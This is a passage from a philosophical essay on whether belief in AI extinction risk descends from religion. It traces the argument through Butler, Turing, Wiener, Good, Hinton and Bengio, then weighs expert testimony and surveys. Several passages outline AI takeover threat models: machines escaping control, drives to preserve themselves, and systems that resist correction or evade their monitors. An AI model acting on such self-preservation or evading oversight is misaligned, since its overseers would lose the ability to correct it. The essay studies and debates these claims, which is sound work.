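5. So by their own standard they aren't entitled to believe in progress.

The first two steps of Löwith's argument are historical. Only the third counts against belief in progress, and it would count just as much if the idea were new. Löwith therefore needn't be committing the genetic fallacy, but he has to show that the belief has no other support.

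Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s by denying the second step. Christians had expected God to break into history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress extrapolate from what is already happening within it, as astronomers did when they noticed that each generation could build on the last one's observations. Blumenberg also thought Löwith was treating the idea of progress as property stolen from the church, like land seized by the state. To prove a theft, one would have to identify the property and show that the church had originally owned it.

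Blumenberg still had to explain why progress so often sounds like salvation. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When the world didn't end as expected, people stopped believing the Christian answer but kept asking the question, and they stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it. Blumenberg called this reoccupation. In his view, the idea of progress is legitimate, but some of what people say when they use it to answer the inherited question is nonsense.

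Moynihan thinks something similar is happening with AI. He considers the fear that AI could cause human extinction legitimate, as the modest idea of progress was. But he calls existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the gap that religion left, so people may stretch the idea too far. His example is the conviction that alignment would give history a perfect final state, which somebody has to lock in quickly and then spread across the universe.

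Unlike Löwith's, this use of history gives a reason to distrust some claims about AI more than others. Nobody needs a religious inheritance to wonder whether the next model could help someone make a pathogen. Whether all of cosmic history depends on the next ten years is more like a question inherited from religion, though the answer could still be yes. Blumenberg also contrasts events that break into history from outside with trends within it. Forecasts that extend measured trends in computing resemble the work of the astronomers he discusses, while a Singularity beyond which nobody can predict anything looks more like an event from outside.

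It is hard to tell which questions about AI come from Christianity. Norse and Hindu traditions also have stories about how the world ends. If people everywhere ask such questions, people in the West might have asked them about AI even without Christianity.

### Apocalypse and extinction

In a 2020 book, Moynihan argued that the idea of human extinction is modern and distinct from religious apocalypse. In an apocalypse, the moral order of the universe is completed: God judges everyone, the wicked get what they deserve, and history is shown to have a purpose. Extinction ends moral order, because the creatures who cared about right and wrong disappear while the universe continues. People could conceive of this only once they knew that species can die out and doubted that the universe is arranged to preserve what we value.

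By this standard, Yudkowsky's prediction is about extinction. The AI he describes kills everyone, for reasons unrelated to whether they are just or unjust. That counts heavily against Thelot's six steps, which end in utopia, but it is weaker evidence about whether the prediction descends from religion. An idea can lose its most important part and still descend from an older one, so a critic could say that the prediction of extinction is what remains of the idea of the apocalypse after people stop believing in God.

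Moynihan has since qualified the contrast. He still thinks extinction is a new idea, but he now thinks people who write about it are especially tempted to make it serve religious needs. He suspects he did so himself at the end of his book, when he wondered whether intellect might have a cosmic duty to triumph over nature.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds nothing in the popular writing of the Industrial Revolution that expresses a fear of technology destroying the world, but finds that fear everywhere after 1918. If Christian habits of mind were enough to produce it, it should have spread with industry. The essay instead attributes it to the First World War, in which trucks brought men to the front in masses and machine guns killed them by the hundred. The dates fit Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot" and in which robots wipe out nearly everyone.

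But people whose fear came from the war still expressed it in biblical terms. The essay quotes T. A. Rickard, a mining engineer who warned in 1932 that civilisation might destroy itself with its own weapons, and who referred to the Gadarene swine, Daniel and Nineveh within two paragraphs. Čapek's play ends with two robots as a new Adam and Eve. Someone who noticed only the language would trace both men's fears to scripture and overlook the influence of the war.

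### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

Fears about intelligent machines have a documented history of their own, and it begins before 1918. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, where he was farming sheep. He had emigrated after deciding not to become a clergyman like his father. *On the Origin of Species* was four years old. Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, argued roughly as follows:

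1. Machines develop from simple ancestors, as animals do, but much faster. The watch has evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.
2. Human needs select among machines as nature selects among animals.
3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this will be to machines what intellect has been to us.
4. So machines will eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world".

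He offered the bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as evidence that machines evolve. The bump had once been a broad base that kept the heat off the table, and had shrunk to a useless remnant. He expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat people kindly because machines would need somebody to feed and repair them. Then he called, at least half jokingly, for the immediate destruction of every machine on Earth.

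Butler does use religious language. His future machines are "glorious creatures" who know nothing of sin, shame or sorrow, and they sound like angels. We can apply the test that separated Lemaître from Velikovsky to him too, by removing the religious material and seeing what is left. The angelic passage describes how good the machines will be, so removing it doesn't weaken the argument that they will take over. That argument is not very strong to begin with, because it rests on an analogy with Darwinian evolution.

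In a lecture in Manchester in 1951, Alan Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip us. They wouldn't die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He gave no argument that being cleverer would put them in control. He presented religion as a likely opponent of such machines, joking that people would object to them unless religious toleration had improved since Galileo's day. A year earlier, he had answered the objection that only a being with an immortal soul can think.

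*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960) supplied much of what Turing had left out. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), started from a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He reasoned that if machines can outdo their makers and act too fast for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. A machine that learned to win war games by the rules might win on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including the nation's survival.

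Wiener illustrated his 1960 argument with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. He later wrote a book on cybernetics and religion, *God & Golem, Inc.*, in which he connected the evaluation of human purposes with ethics and "the whole normative side of religion". So he had religious stories in mind and enjoyed using them, but the argument depends only on the claims that machines can learn, that they are fast, and that people specify goals badly.

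The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anybody needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

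One engineering objection is that each improvement could be harder to find than the last, in which case the explosion would fizzle out. Good's paper is also hopeful, and opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine soon. In 1998 Good wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines taking over. He added that man would probably build the *deus ex machina* in his own image, but this was a joke and not his reason for expecting extinction. Gizmodo reports that he gave God's existence a small positive probability so that evidence could change his mind.

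None of the four used a religious premise. Religion may still have influenced them, since all four grew up among people who knew the Bible, and their upbringing may have made it easier to imagine a superior being. But the idea of dangerous AI has roots in Darwin's biology and in computing, and one can follow the argument from Butler onwards without relying on God. There is much better evidence that the ideas of uploading and digital resurrection descend from religion. The two lines of thought meet in the work of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good at length and helped to spread the word "singularity", which Kurzweil later used in a title.

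### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

We can't tell from a concept's history why a particular person accepts it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, had known for years that some people feared superintelligent machines. Both became seriously worried in 2023 and have explained why.

Hinton said in interviews that May that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, and came to suspect that the computers already had a better method. A thousand copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do. He was also impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny, and that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any person, even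 though it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He saw danger in this because there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

Bengio said that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes and found them reassuring. Over the next few months, concern about its abilities outweighed that reassurance. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. He wrote that he had met the arguments about risk long before but hadn't taken them to heart, probably partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work. Thinking about the future of his children and grandchild made the arguments harder to ignore.

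People can be sincerely wrong about what persuaded them. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When explaining their choice, they cited the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Hinton and Bengio are scientists, so they would naturally remember being persuaded by science.

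The influence of a Christian culture can't by itself explain why Hinton and Bengio became worried in 2023. Whatever they absorbed from it, they had absorbed decades earlier, and for most of that time they weren't worried. It could still have made them receptive to whatever changed their minds. The new models can't be the whole explanation either, because press coverage and what their colleagues were saying also changed in early 2023, and LeCun saw the same models without becoming worried.

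There is very little evidence about less famous believers in AI risk. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 84% said they weren't religious, and about 30% came from families with no religion. So many of them had probably left a family religion, as Torres did, and some may have felt the same need to replace it. But many people have left a family religion without coming to fear AI. To learn anything from these figures, one would have to compare the users who believe in AI risk with those who don't.

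### What sustains the belief now

The historical evidence supports a religious origin for the hope that AI will bring immortality and a perfect world, but gives much less support for a religious origin of the fear that AI will kill us. It can only suggest possible reasons for an individual's belief, which someone would then have to check against that person's life. It doesn't show what sustains anyone's belief today, because a person can keep a belief for different reasons than the ones that first led to it. For example, someone might first believe in black holes because a teacher described them, and later because of an image of one.

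We can learn what sustains a belief by seeing what changes it. In 2025 Hinton said he had become somewhat more hopeful because he had thought of a new approach, building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. The idea may be a poor one, and he may have liked it more because it was his own, but his fear eased when he thought he saw a technical solution.

Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests a larger test. If a Christian background sustains AI-risk belief, the belief should be rarer among equally well-informed people without one. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches in Beijing, and several other Chinese scientists have signed public warnings about extreme risks from AI. They may well have got the concept from the West, but people can adopt an idea without sharing the background it came from. A few signatures can't settle the matter. A survey asking researchers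 in several countries about their upbringing and which arguments they have read would be better evidence than more parallels between AI and religious ideas.

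## Belief in AI risk that rests on other people's word

Most people who have heard Geoffrey Hinton's warning can't check what he says about neural networks. If they worry about AI, it is largely because people like him do. They are relying on an argument about Hinton, roughly that he wouldn't be so concerned unless there were something to be concerned about. How he came to be concerned is relevant to whether that argument is good, so a critic who raises it isn't committing the genetic fallacy.

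### When the belief is the evidence

Klement adds three forms to his list of arguments from origins:

6. People believe something, and the best explanation is that the fact itself caused their belief. So it is true.
7. People believe something, and the best explanation is that a reliable process produced their belief. So it is probably true.
8. Someone has argued in one of these two ways, but something else explains the belief better. So their argument fails.

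Writing in 2002, Klement gives the example of his own conviction that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens. He imagines that he can't remember where he learned this. He knows that he doesn't form such beliefs by guessing, so he probably read it in a newspaper, and it is probably true.

People also argue this way about larger matters. Someone might say that so many people share the same moral intuitions because there are moral truths, which they have somehow perceived, or that whole communities have believed the scriptures about Jesus for centuries because a man much like the one in the scriptures lived. Klement doesn't endorse either argument. He points out that a critic may answer the second by suggesting that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. This reply is fair, even though it sounds exactly like the genetic fallacy, because the original argument was already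 about what caused the belief. As with the magic eight-ball, the reply defeats only that argument and doesn't show that the belief is false.

A critic needs a better explanation, not just a possible one. Klement imagines seeing a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store. We would naturally infer that he will buy something. He might be a robber, but that possibility doesn't undermine the inference unless we notice that he is wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. Likewise, someone who suggests that AI experts *might* be anxious, vain or under their friends' influence has raised a possibility without giving evidence for it.

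The sixth form, like the argument about the cat on the mat, can't support a forecast, so an appeal to expert opinion about AI has to use the seventh form. The reliable process would then be something like studying AI systems and reasoning carefully about them.

Derek Parfit's point about evolution and widespread agreement also applies here. Nobody can cite the agreement as support if "we would all have this attitude even if it was not justified". Kahane finds this point too weak when applied to a person's own intuitions, but it is about right for someone who relies only on other people's opinions.

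Roger White makes a similar point with a fuel gauge. A driver who sees the needle at "full" has good reason to think there is petrol in the tank. If she learns that the needle is stuck, she loses that reason, because it would point to "full" even if the tank were empty. White thinks this lesson applies better to other people's beliefs than to one's own. An outsider uses Hinton's concern as evidence about AI, just as the driver uses the needle's position as evidence about the tank. But Hinton himself relies on what he knows about the machines, which he can re-examine, rather than on the fact that he believes AI is dangerous.

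Klement's Olympics example is an exception, because there he does treat his own belief as a gauge. Many people are probably in the same position about AI. A man who read a book about the risk five years ago may have forgotten all its arguments and remember only that they convinced him. If he then learns that he was unusually suggestible that year, he has lost much the same thing as the driver, although he can read the book again.

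### Statements and signatures

The best-known appeal to expert concern is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It contains no argument, so readers can learn from it only that these people were willing to sign.

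The Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a short statement would make this easier. If they did find it hard, the first signatures were better evidence than later ones. A researcher who risks ridicule to say something probably has a reason. Once several hundred respected colleagues have signed, signing carries little risk and may even help a researcher's reputation.

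A more recent appeal came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) reproduces his post saying that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is over. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said he had heard executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. Others in the field then backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

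Coxon's post is almost a textbook case of Klement's seventh form, and he answers in advance the rival explanation that such warnings are marketing. His answer is fairly good, since someone who resigns and accuses his employer of recklessness is probably not marketing its products. But it only shows that he is sincere, and perhaps that his colleagues are. People who work long hours together on something they all think is momentous could sincerely frighten one another.

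Other statements have less to do with expertise. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups can say what their members want from AI, but their endorsement is hardly evidence about whether a machine could escape human control, and I doubt most of them meant it to be.

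In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) offers a possible rival explanation for this concern, saying that the "true origin" of the extinction warning is a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge. The essay predicted that machines would design ever better machines until we could no longer understand the world. If the hundreds of people who signed the warning were only repeating Vinge, their signatures would add no evidence beyond his own testimony.

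This is doubtful as history, since I. J. Good published the argument in 1965, as Klainerman himself mentions, and Butler, Turing and Wiener had written about machines escaping our control before that. Getting an idea from someone else also doesn't make a person's agreement worthless. Nearly every physicist learned relativity from Einstein's work or from people who had read it, but they could have found a mistake in it, and some tried hard to. Klainerman's main argument doesn't rely on the history. He argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is very different from building a system that keeps improving itself, and the signatories would have to answer this objection.

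### Three concerned experts

Concern from several experts is much stronger evidence if they judged independently than if they repeated one another. Suppose a woman who knows little about AI puts the chance that it is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that three experts are concerned. She thinks an expert who looks into the matter has a 60% chance of becoming concerned if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. An expert's concern is therefore three times as likely if the danger is real, so by Bayes' rule each independent expert's concern triples her odds.

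| How the three experts came to be concerned | The odds are multiplied by | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Each looked into it independently | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 75% |
| All three copied one source who had looked into it | 3 | 25% |
| They would be concerned regardless | 1 | 10% |

In all three cases, she hears that three experts are worried. Whether she should end up at 75% or stay where she was depends only on how the experts came to their belief.

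Usually she won't know that history. Suppose she is 90% sure that the experts are independent, but thinks there is a 10% chance that all three belong to a group whose members would be concerned whatever the truth was. One might expect so small a suspicion to make little difference. In fact their concern now multiplies the odds by less than three:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6^3 + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.2^3 + 0.1} = \frac{0.2944}{0.1072} \approx 2.7$$

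The top line is the chance that all three experts would be concerned if the danger were real, and the bottom line is the chance that they would be if it weren't. She ends up at about 23%, not 75%. If there is no danger, three independent experts will all be concerned less than 1% of the time, so when all three are, even an unlikely alternative explanation deserves a lot of weight.

A modest and reasonable suspicion would therefore remove most of the force of the experts' agreement, so critics of AI-risk belief don't have to prove that the experts belong to anything like a religion. But the suspicion has to fit the experts in question. Hinton and Bengio knew of the arguments for years without worrying much, so they can't be people who would be concerned regardless. They may have influenced each other, or been influenced by the same headlines in early 2023, in which case their joint concern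 would count for more than one witness but less than two independent ones.

The woman also needs to know how many experts have looked into the matter and aren't concerned, which a list of signatories can't show, however long it is. On her assumptions, an expert who looks into it would be unconcerned 40% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so each unconcerned expert halves the odds of danger. If she finds three independent experts who aren't concerned, in addition to the three who are, the chance of danger falls from 75% to 27%. If she finds five, it falls to about 9%, slightly below where she began.

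Agreement among language models raises the same difficulty. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The typical answer was 10%. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including a great deal of human argument about AI risk and probably reports of earlier surveys, so the answers should not be counted as 241 separate opinions.

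### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys have an advantage over signed statements because they can include researchers who aren't worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) also tried to find out what distinguishes those who worry from those who don't. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

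He found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

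Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the step in the usual argument for AI risk about an AI staying switched on and acquiring resources. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew such ideas were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

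Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, the concern of people who have studied the arguments is good evidence for everyone else. But familiarity can also result from belief, because people learn the vocabulary of groups they join, and people who are already worried read more about the danger. People who can define transubstantiation, for example, are probably more likely than others to believe in it, but that doesn't show that disbelief comes from not knowing the word. One term Field asked about, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and knowing it may be better evidence that someone reads LessWrong than that they understand AI.

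The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship that also paid for the study.

Another of Field's results helps more. He gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Because he assigned the texts at random, any difference in opinion afterwards would have been due to the reading and not to the readers' social circles. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the theory that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though participants read for only five minutes.

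The other result counts against the theory that concern is only a matter of membership. About half the sample agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". They must have got the idea from outside the technical writing on AI safety. Some probably worked it out for themselves, and others may have got it from films.

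O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed a much larger survey, with answers from 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Because the question asked only for their greatest worry, the 3% figure doesn't show how many were worried about extinction at all.

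The question asks for only one worry, though, and people don't always name the least likely and most terrible one. A parent who thinks her son has a small chance of dying in a car crash may still say she worries most about his schoolwork. An earlier survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, asked for probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered that survey's question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Many researchers could have given both sets of answers without contradicting themselves.

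Neither survey reached a representative group. Grace and her colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view. If others refused for the same reason, the results exaggerate researchers' concern. Fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed their survey, in the summer of 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests opinion has moved, although researchers could favour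 slowing down because they worry about jobs or misinformation.

The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was an extreme case of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer to almost the same question, asked before the event began, was about 50%, ten times the researchers'. A reporter who interviewed only that audience would have found a strong consensus, but like the guests at Adam's party, they may well have held their opinions before they arrived.

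O'Donovan and colleagues did find more concern among researchers who thought that human-level AI was inevitable. Of these, 5% gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others. This looks more like a difference in what people expect machines to be able to do, which evidence can settle. It needn't be a sign of belonging to a worried community, because those who thought human-level AI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

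These surveys can't show whether knowledge or membership contributes more to concern, because most people who study AI risk chose to. A better test would follow people who are required to study it, such as students on a compulsory course or civil servants assigned to write a report. If most of them became more worried, and stayed that way after moving on to other work, an outsider could put much more trust in the experts' concern.

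### Calling other people biased

Critics and defenders of AI-risk belief can both quickly dismiss experts who disagree with them by calling those experts biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, accepts that this is sometimes reasonable. Suppose you think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel at a school music contest. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. This gives you a reason to discount his opinion without assuming yours is correct, which is the sort of independent reason Vavova asks for.

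But Ballantyne thinks people have good grounds for this much less often than they suppose. Fathers tend to be biased, but Aksel's father might also be a professional judge of such contests, trained to judge his own pupils fairly. You have to look for facts like that too, and people seldom do when someone has just disagreed with them. You also need reason to think you don't have a similar bias. If you are Kirsten's mother, you can't dismiss Aksel's father as a biased parent, because the same objection applies to you.

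People are very bad at judging this last point. Psychologists have found that we tend to see much more bias in others than in ourselves, which they call the bias blind spot. We judge other people by what they do, but look for our own bias through introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. We also tend to assume that we see things as they are, so anyone who knows the facts and still disagrees must have a motive. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than students who supported it did.

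Ballantyne compares a person who knows about the blind spot to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed. If she suspects this is happening, she can't reassure herself by rechecking her fuel calculations and finding that they look right. She needs an oxygen detector. There is no such instrument for bias, and the techniques that psychologists recommend are unreliable. One is to argue against your own opinion, but people who try hard to do this sometimes become more confident that they were right.

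So a critic who says that AI-safety researchers need to feel important should ask what he would like to be true, and whether he has looked for anything that might offset their vanity, such as the much larger salaries some of them could earn by building AI instead. A defender who says that sceptics in the industry are protecting their investments should do the same. Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that AI won't replace the most creative part of mathematics. Saying that he is defending his profession, or that the mathematicians who disagree with him enjoy sounding prophetic, is easy but doesn't help us work out whether he is right.

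Ballantyne concludes that people who can't explain away their opponents' views should usually become less confident. A critic should then treat Hinton and Bengio's concern as some evidence of danger, and a believer should give similar weight to the view of Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is close to zero.

The way experts were selected is often a better reason than bias for discounting them, though Ballantyne mentions it only in a footnote. A sensible juror knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support her side. He can ask how many she called before she found these three, and whether all three had read the same report. He doesn't have to think that any of them is vain or dishonest, or compare their motives with his own.

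## The debunking argument against AI-risk belief, premise by premise

An outsider who finds that the experts were badly selected has reason to discount their opinion, but hasn't shown that any of them is wrong to hold it. For that, a critic has to argue about the believers themselves. None of the critics in this dispute sets out such an argument in full. The strongest version, about a believer S, would be:

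1. S believes in AI risk because of apocalyptic patterns of thought that she inherited.
2. Those patterns would have led her to this belief whatever the evidence about AI had been.
3. She has no independent support for it.
4. So her belief is unjustified.

Someone with an apocalyptic pattern of thought finds it natural to think that history is heading for one decisive event, which will come soon and bring either ruin or rescue. This pattern is a habit and needn't involve any doctrine, so even an atheist can pick it up, for example from films.

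The first two steps are Kahane's causal and epistemic premises, with the latter in the form that suits forecasts. The third step makes his condition about reasons a person finds later into a separate premise. The argument is valid, provided a belief needs some support to be justified.

The claim about origin matters as well as the claim about independent support, because a belief's origin can discredit support the believer would otherwise have. A belief with no support would be unjustified wherever it came from, but people nearly always have some. It may seem obvious to S that a cleverer machine would get its way, or everyone she respects may say so. If she learns that an inherited habit produced that impression or her friends' opinion, she shouldn't count it as support, but she still has no reason to ignore an experiment. A believer's history therefore helps a critic most when the belief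 rests on impressions or on other people's word.

### The evidence for each premise

To support the causal premise, a critic needs evidence about particular people. One could ask students, before they hear any arguments about AI, whether they expect history to end in some decisive event, and then see whether the arguments mainly persuade those who do. Nobody in the dispute has done anything like this. Geraci's history is the best evidence of descent from religion, but it mainly concerns the hope of a digital heaven. Thelot's six steps show only a resemblance to religion.

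To support the epistemic premise, a critic has to know what believers do when the evidence changes. Barnett and colleagues address this for only two people, Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that the two men worked out their views well before language models existed, didn't foresee them, and didn't predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly. Yet the two men have treated each development as compatible with what they had always thought. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the men reinterpret their old claims or made claims vague enough to fit anything, and either would support the epistemic premise. But the essay doesn't quote the old claims, so a reader can't compare them with what happened. Even a complete record of the two men's forecasts would be little evidence about Geoffrey Hinton, who changed his mind in 2023.

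A critic can easily show that a believer has no independent support if that believer has never read anything on the subject. To show this for every believer, the critic would first have to win the debate about AI risk by showing that all the arguments and evidence for it are worthless. There is therefore no quick way to debunk all believers' views at once, and the three believers discussed next differ a good deal.

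### Owen, who relies on his housemates

Owen moved into a shared house where everyone took the danger from AI for granted, and now he does too. Unlike Ruth, who has read both sides, he can't give an argument for it.

The causal premise is doubtful in Owen's case. He believes in AI risk because his housemates do, and in a house full of sceptics he would have become a sceptic. Wanting to agree with the people one lives with is not apocalyptic. A critic could cite this wish instead of the apocalyptic pattern and reach the same conclusion, so religion adds very little to the case against Owen. To give religion a larger role, the critic would have to find out where the housemates got their opinion and show that the apocalyptic pattern influenced it there.

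Whether Owen has independent support depends on the same chain of people. A woman who learned from her teacher that the continents move has never seen the measurements, but the teacher's knowledge goes back to geologists who made them. If geologists changed their minds, the textbooks would eventually change too. Owen's belief has some support of this kind if the chain leads to people who have tested AI models or worked through the arguments, and if his housemates would have told him about a retraction. It has hardly any if the chain leads to one admired writer whose claims nobody in the house has checked.

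Owen doesn't know which of these is true. Once he has good reason to suspect the worse one, he should stop being confident until he has looked into it. The debunking argument is stronger against him than against most believers, but he can fix the problem with a few weeks of reading. He should start with the objections, since he will hear the answers to them from his housemates anyway.

### Meera, who found the arguments convincing

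Meera knew nobody who worried about AI. She read a book about it and disliked the conclusion, but she couldn't find a mistake in the argument and was persuaded. It was the usual argument, as set out by Swoboda and colleagues, which starts with the difficulty of specifying goals and ends with a machine that successfully resists correction.

Meera can check whether the conclusion follows from the steps without knowing who thought of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made this point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had criticised both the arguments and how the idea and its believers look from outside. MIRI replied that once you have heard someone's good arguments, you needn't put much weight on whether he first looked like a crank. MIRI also doubts that studying human psychology alone can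 teach us much about the outside world, and gives the Wright brothers as an example, as Yudkowsky did in 2008.

A belief's suspicious appearance is a reasonable guide for someone who hasn't heard the arguments for it, and good arguments make that guide unnecessary. But the Wright brothers settled the debate over their machine by flying it. Someone who had only heard their plans would have had to judge whether the engine was light enough and whether the pilot could keep the machine level. Most of Meera's argument has to be judged in the same way, without a demonstration.

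| Part of the argument | What Meera can check | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are hard to specify | Programs have found unintended ways to score points | Whether engineers will catch the serious mistakes in time |
| Most goals favour survival and resources | A system that is off can't pursue its goal | Whether this tendency would be strong enough to override training |
| Self-improvement leads far beyond human ability | How fast AI has improved so far | Whether further improvements will get harder to find |
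| The system resists and wins | Whether current models can evade their monitors | Whether people with AI systems of their own could still stop it |

A critique of believers' psychology is relevant to the right-hand column but not the middle one, because in the right-hand column Meera relies on her own sense of what is plausible, or on that of the people who wrote her book.

An inherited habit of expecting ruin or rescue could distort these judgements by making any force, however small, seem irresistible. Someone with this habit might mistake a slight tendency to avoid being switched off for a drive that no training can restrain, or assume that a feedback loop must lead to an explosion. They might think a law that would delay a dangerous project by five years is worthless because it wouldn't stop the project for ever. People with no religious background make this mistake too, so finding it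 in someone's reasoning doesn't prove where it came from. Meera can still look for it in her own thinking, because it is a mistake whatever its origin.

Even a modest distortion can have a large effect, because the judgements multiply. Suppose that Meera gives each of the four a 70% chance of going the dangerous way, assuming that the earlier ones have done so, and that without the habit she would have said 50%:

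$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24 \qquad\qquad 0.5^4 \approx 0.06$$

A bias of 20 percentage points in each judgement, which she might never notice, has nearly quadrupled her answer. Without the bias, her answer would be 6%, and she may still think the risk substantial. If her unbiased figure were 30% each time, the result would be below 1%, and she would probably no longer think so. The same arithmetic applies to someone who habitually assumes that things work out. The result is not the total chance of an AI catastrophe, since there are other routes to one. Anyone can also make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument for it into more steps.

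So Meera does have some independent support, namely an argument whose structure she has checked and some facts about machines. But her confidence also depends on judgements that the habit may have influenced. If she finds good evidence that it did, she should lower her estimate by roughly as much as the habit raised it. Whether she can still hold AI-risk belief then depends on her new estimate.

She can test her view by asking whether she has looked for the strongest arguments against it, and whether they changed any of her four figures. She can't rely on the agreement of most people who work on the problem, because people who think AI will be easy to control seldom choose that work.

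### What Barnett and colleagues do to her support

Barnett and colleagues' *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* would be a good test for Meera because it attacks the arguments themselves. If its objections are right, anyone who relied on Yudkowsky and Soares's book has much less support for their belief than they thought.

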